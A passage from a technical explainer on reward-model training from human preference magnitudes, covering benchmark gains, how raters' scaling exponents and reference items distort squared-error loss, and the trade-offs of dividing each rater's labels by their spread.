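| ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues | Human grades | RewardBench 2 | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Comparing preferences at random, Chittepu and colleagues | AI ratings | RewardBench | 75.5 → 78.9 |
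| Comparing preferences at random, Chittepu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | RewardBench | 73.1 → 73.6 |

The results in the table come from different base models and amounts of data, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable. With human grades, the gains are small except with learned thresholds. All the tests in the table count correct rankings, and a model can rank correctly even if the gaps between its scores are the wrong size.

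Two studies came closer to testing the gaps between a reward model's scores. Chittepu and colleagues found that their method raised the correlation between these gaps and the differences in AI ratings from 0.29 to 0.36. In the other study, a reward model with learned thresholds predicted the human grade to within one level on 72.5% of new pairs. The best older method reached 48.7%, even after the researchers fitted thresholds to its scores. Neither result shows that a one-point gap is worth the same on different prompts.

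### How a reference effect enters the loss

Suppose a rater raises every true ratio to the power k. After taking logarithms, an improvement of size z becomes kz. If g is the model's current score gap, the squared error is

(g − kz)².

When g is 0, the push on the scores is proportional to kz. A rating from someone with k = 2 therefore pushes the scores four times as hard as a rating from someone with k = ½ who perceives the same improvement. If the two raters disagree about which answer is better but feel equally strongly, the scores shift toward the answer preferred by the rater who uses larger numbers. Bradley-Terry training would count their choices equally.

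A reference item can create the same imbalance within one rater if it changes the exponent from prompt to prompt. In Fagot and Pokorny's loudness experiment, different reference tones produced exponents of 0.26 and 0.42.

Methods based on grades limit the effect of inconsistent ratios. A scaled loss with weights from 1 to 3 can't count one label more than three times as much as another. ResponseRank is unaffected if a rater stretches all ratios equally, because their order stays the same. But a reference that varies between prompts can still change that order. With the two loudness exponents, an improvement of 1 would become 0.42 and an improvement of 1.3 on another prompt would become 0.34, so the smaller improvement would rank higher.

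### Dividing by each rater's spread

Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. Suppose two raters value the same three improvements, and the second always states three times as much as the first. Their standard deviations are 0.82 and 2.45.

| Improvement | First rater | Second rater | First rater, divided | Second rater, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
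| Small | $1 | $3 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Medium | $2 | $6 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Large | $3 | $9 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

Without the division, squared-error training would fit the averages, $2, $4 and $6, and the second rater would account for three-quarters of each total. The division gives both raters equal influence and leaves the ratios between improvements unchanged. It removes any constant factor, whether from a rater's income, a habit of naming large sums or a stretched scale of log ratios.

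The same numbers could also arise if the first rater judged spelling corrections and the second judged medical corrections that really were three times as valuable. Dividing by the spread would then make a large spelling correction count as much as a large medical one. It would also remove a real difference between two people if one cared three times as much about answer quality.

Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with their theorem that multiplying all of a person's values by a constant does not change which model that person prefers. This holds for each rater separately, but using a different constant for each rater can change which model has the highest average. Whitfill and Slocum want to measure the preferences of a single developer, so they can treat differences in spread as measurement error, but a developer who wants to serve many users with different stakes cannot.

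They also point out that the pooled amounts have a single peak after the division, and take this as a sign that the raters' scales match. But the division gives every rater's amounts the same spread, so a single peak would be likely even if raters meant different things by the same amount.

Dividing by each rater's spread is safer when prompts are assigned at random. With five raters and about 5,000 pairs each, the mix of trivial and serious prompts should be nearly the same for everyone. Dividing is riskier if each rater sees only a few prompts, or if doctors judge the medical answers and programmers judge the code. In those cases, developers could have everyone judge a common set of pairs, calculate each rater's spread from that set alone, and divide the rest of that rater's labels by it. They would need to repeat this regularly if raters' scales drift as much over a week as people's exponents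 for line length did.

Adjusting each rater's scores by a single number cannot correct for a reference that changes from prompt to prompt. A developer could instead divide the scores for each prompt by their spread, which would remove the stretching caused by that prompt's reference. But the typical improvement would then be the same size on every prompt, so correcting a spelling mistake could again count as much as correcting a dangerous medical error.
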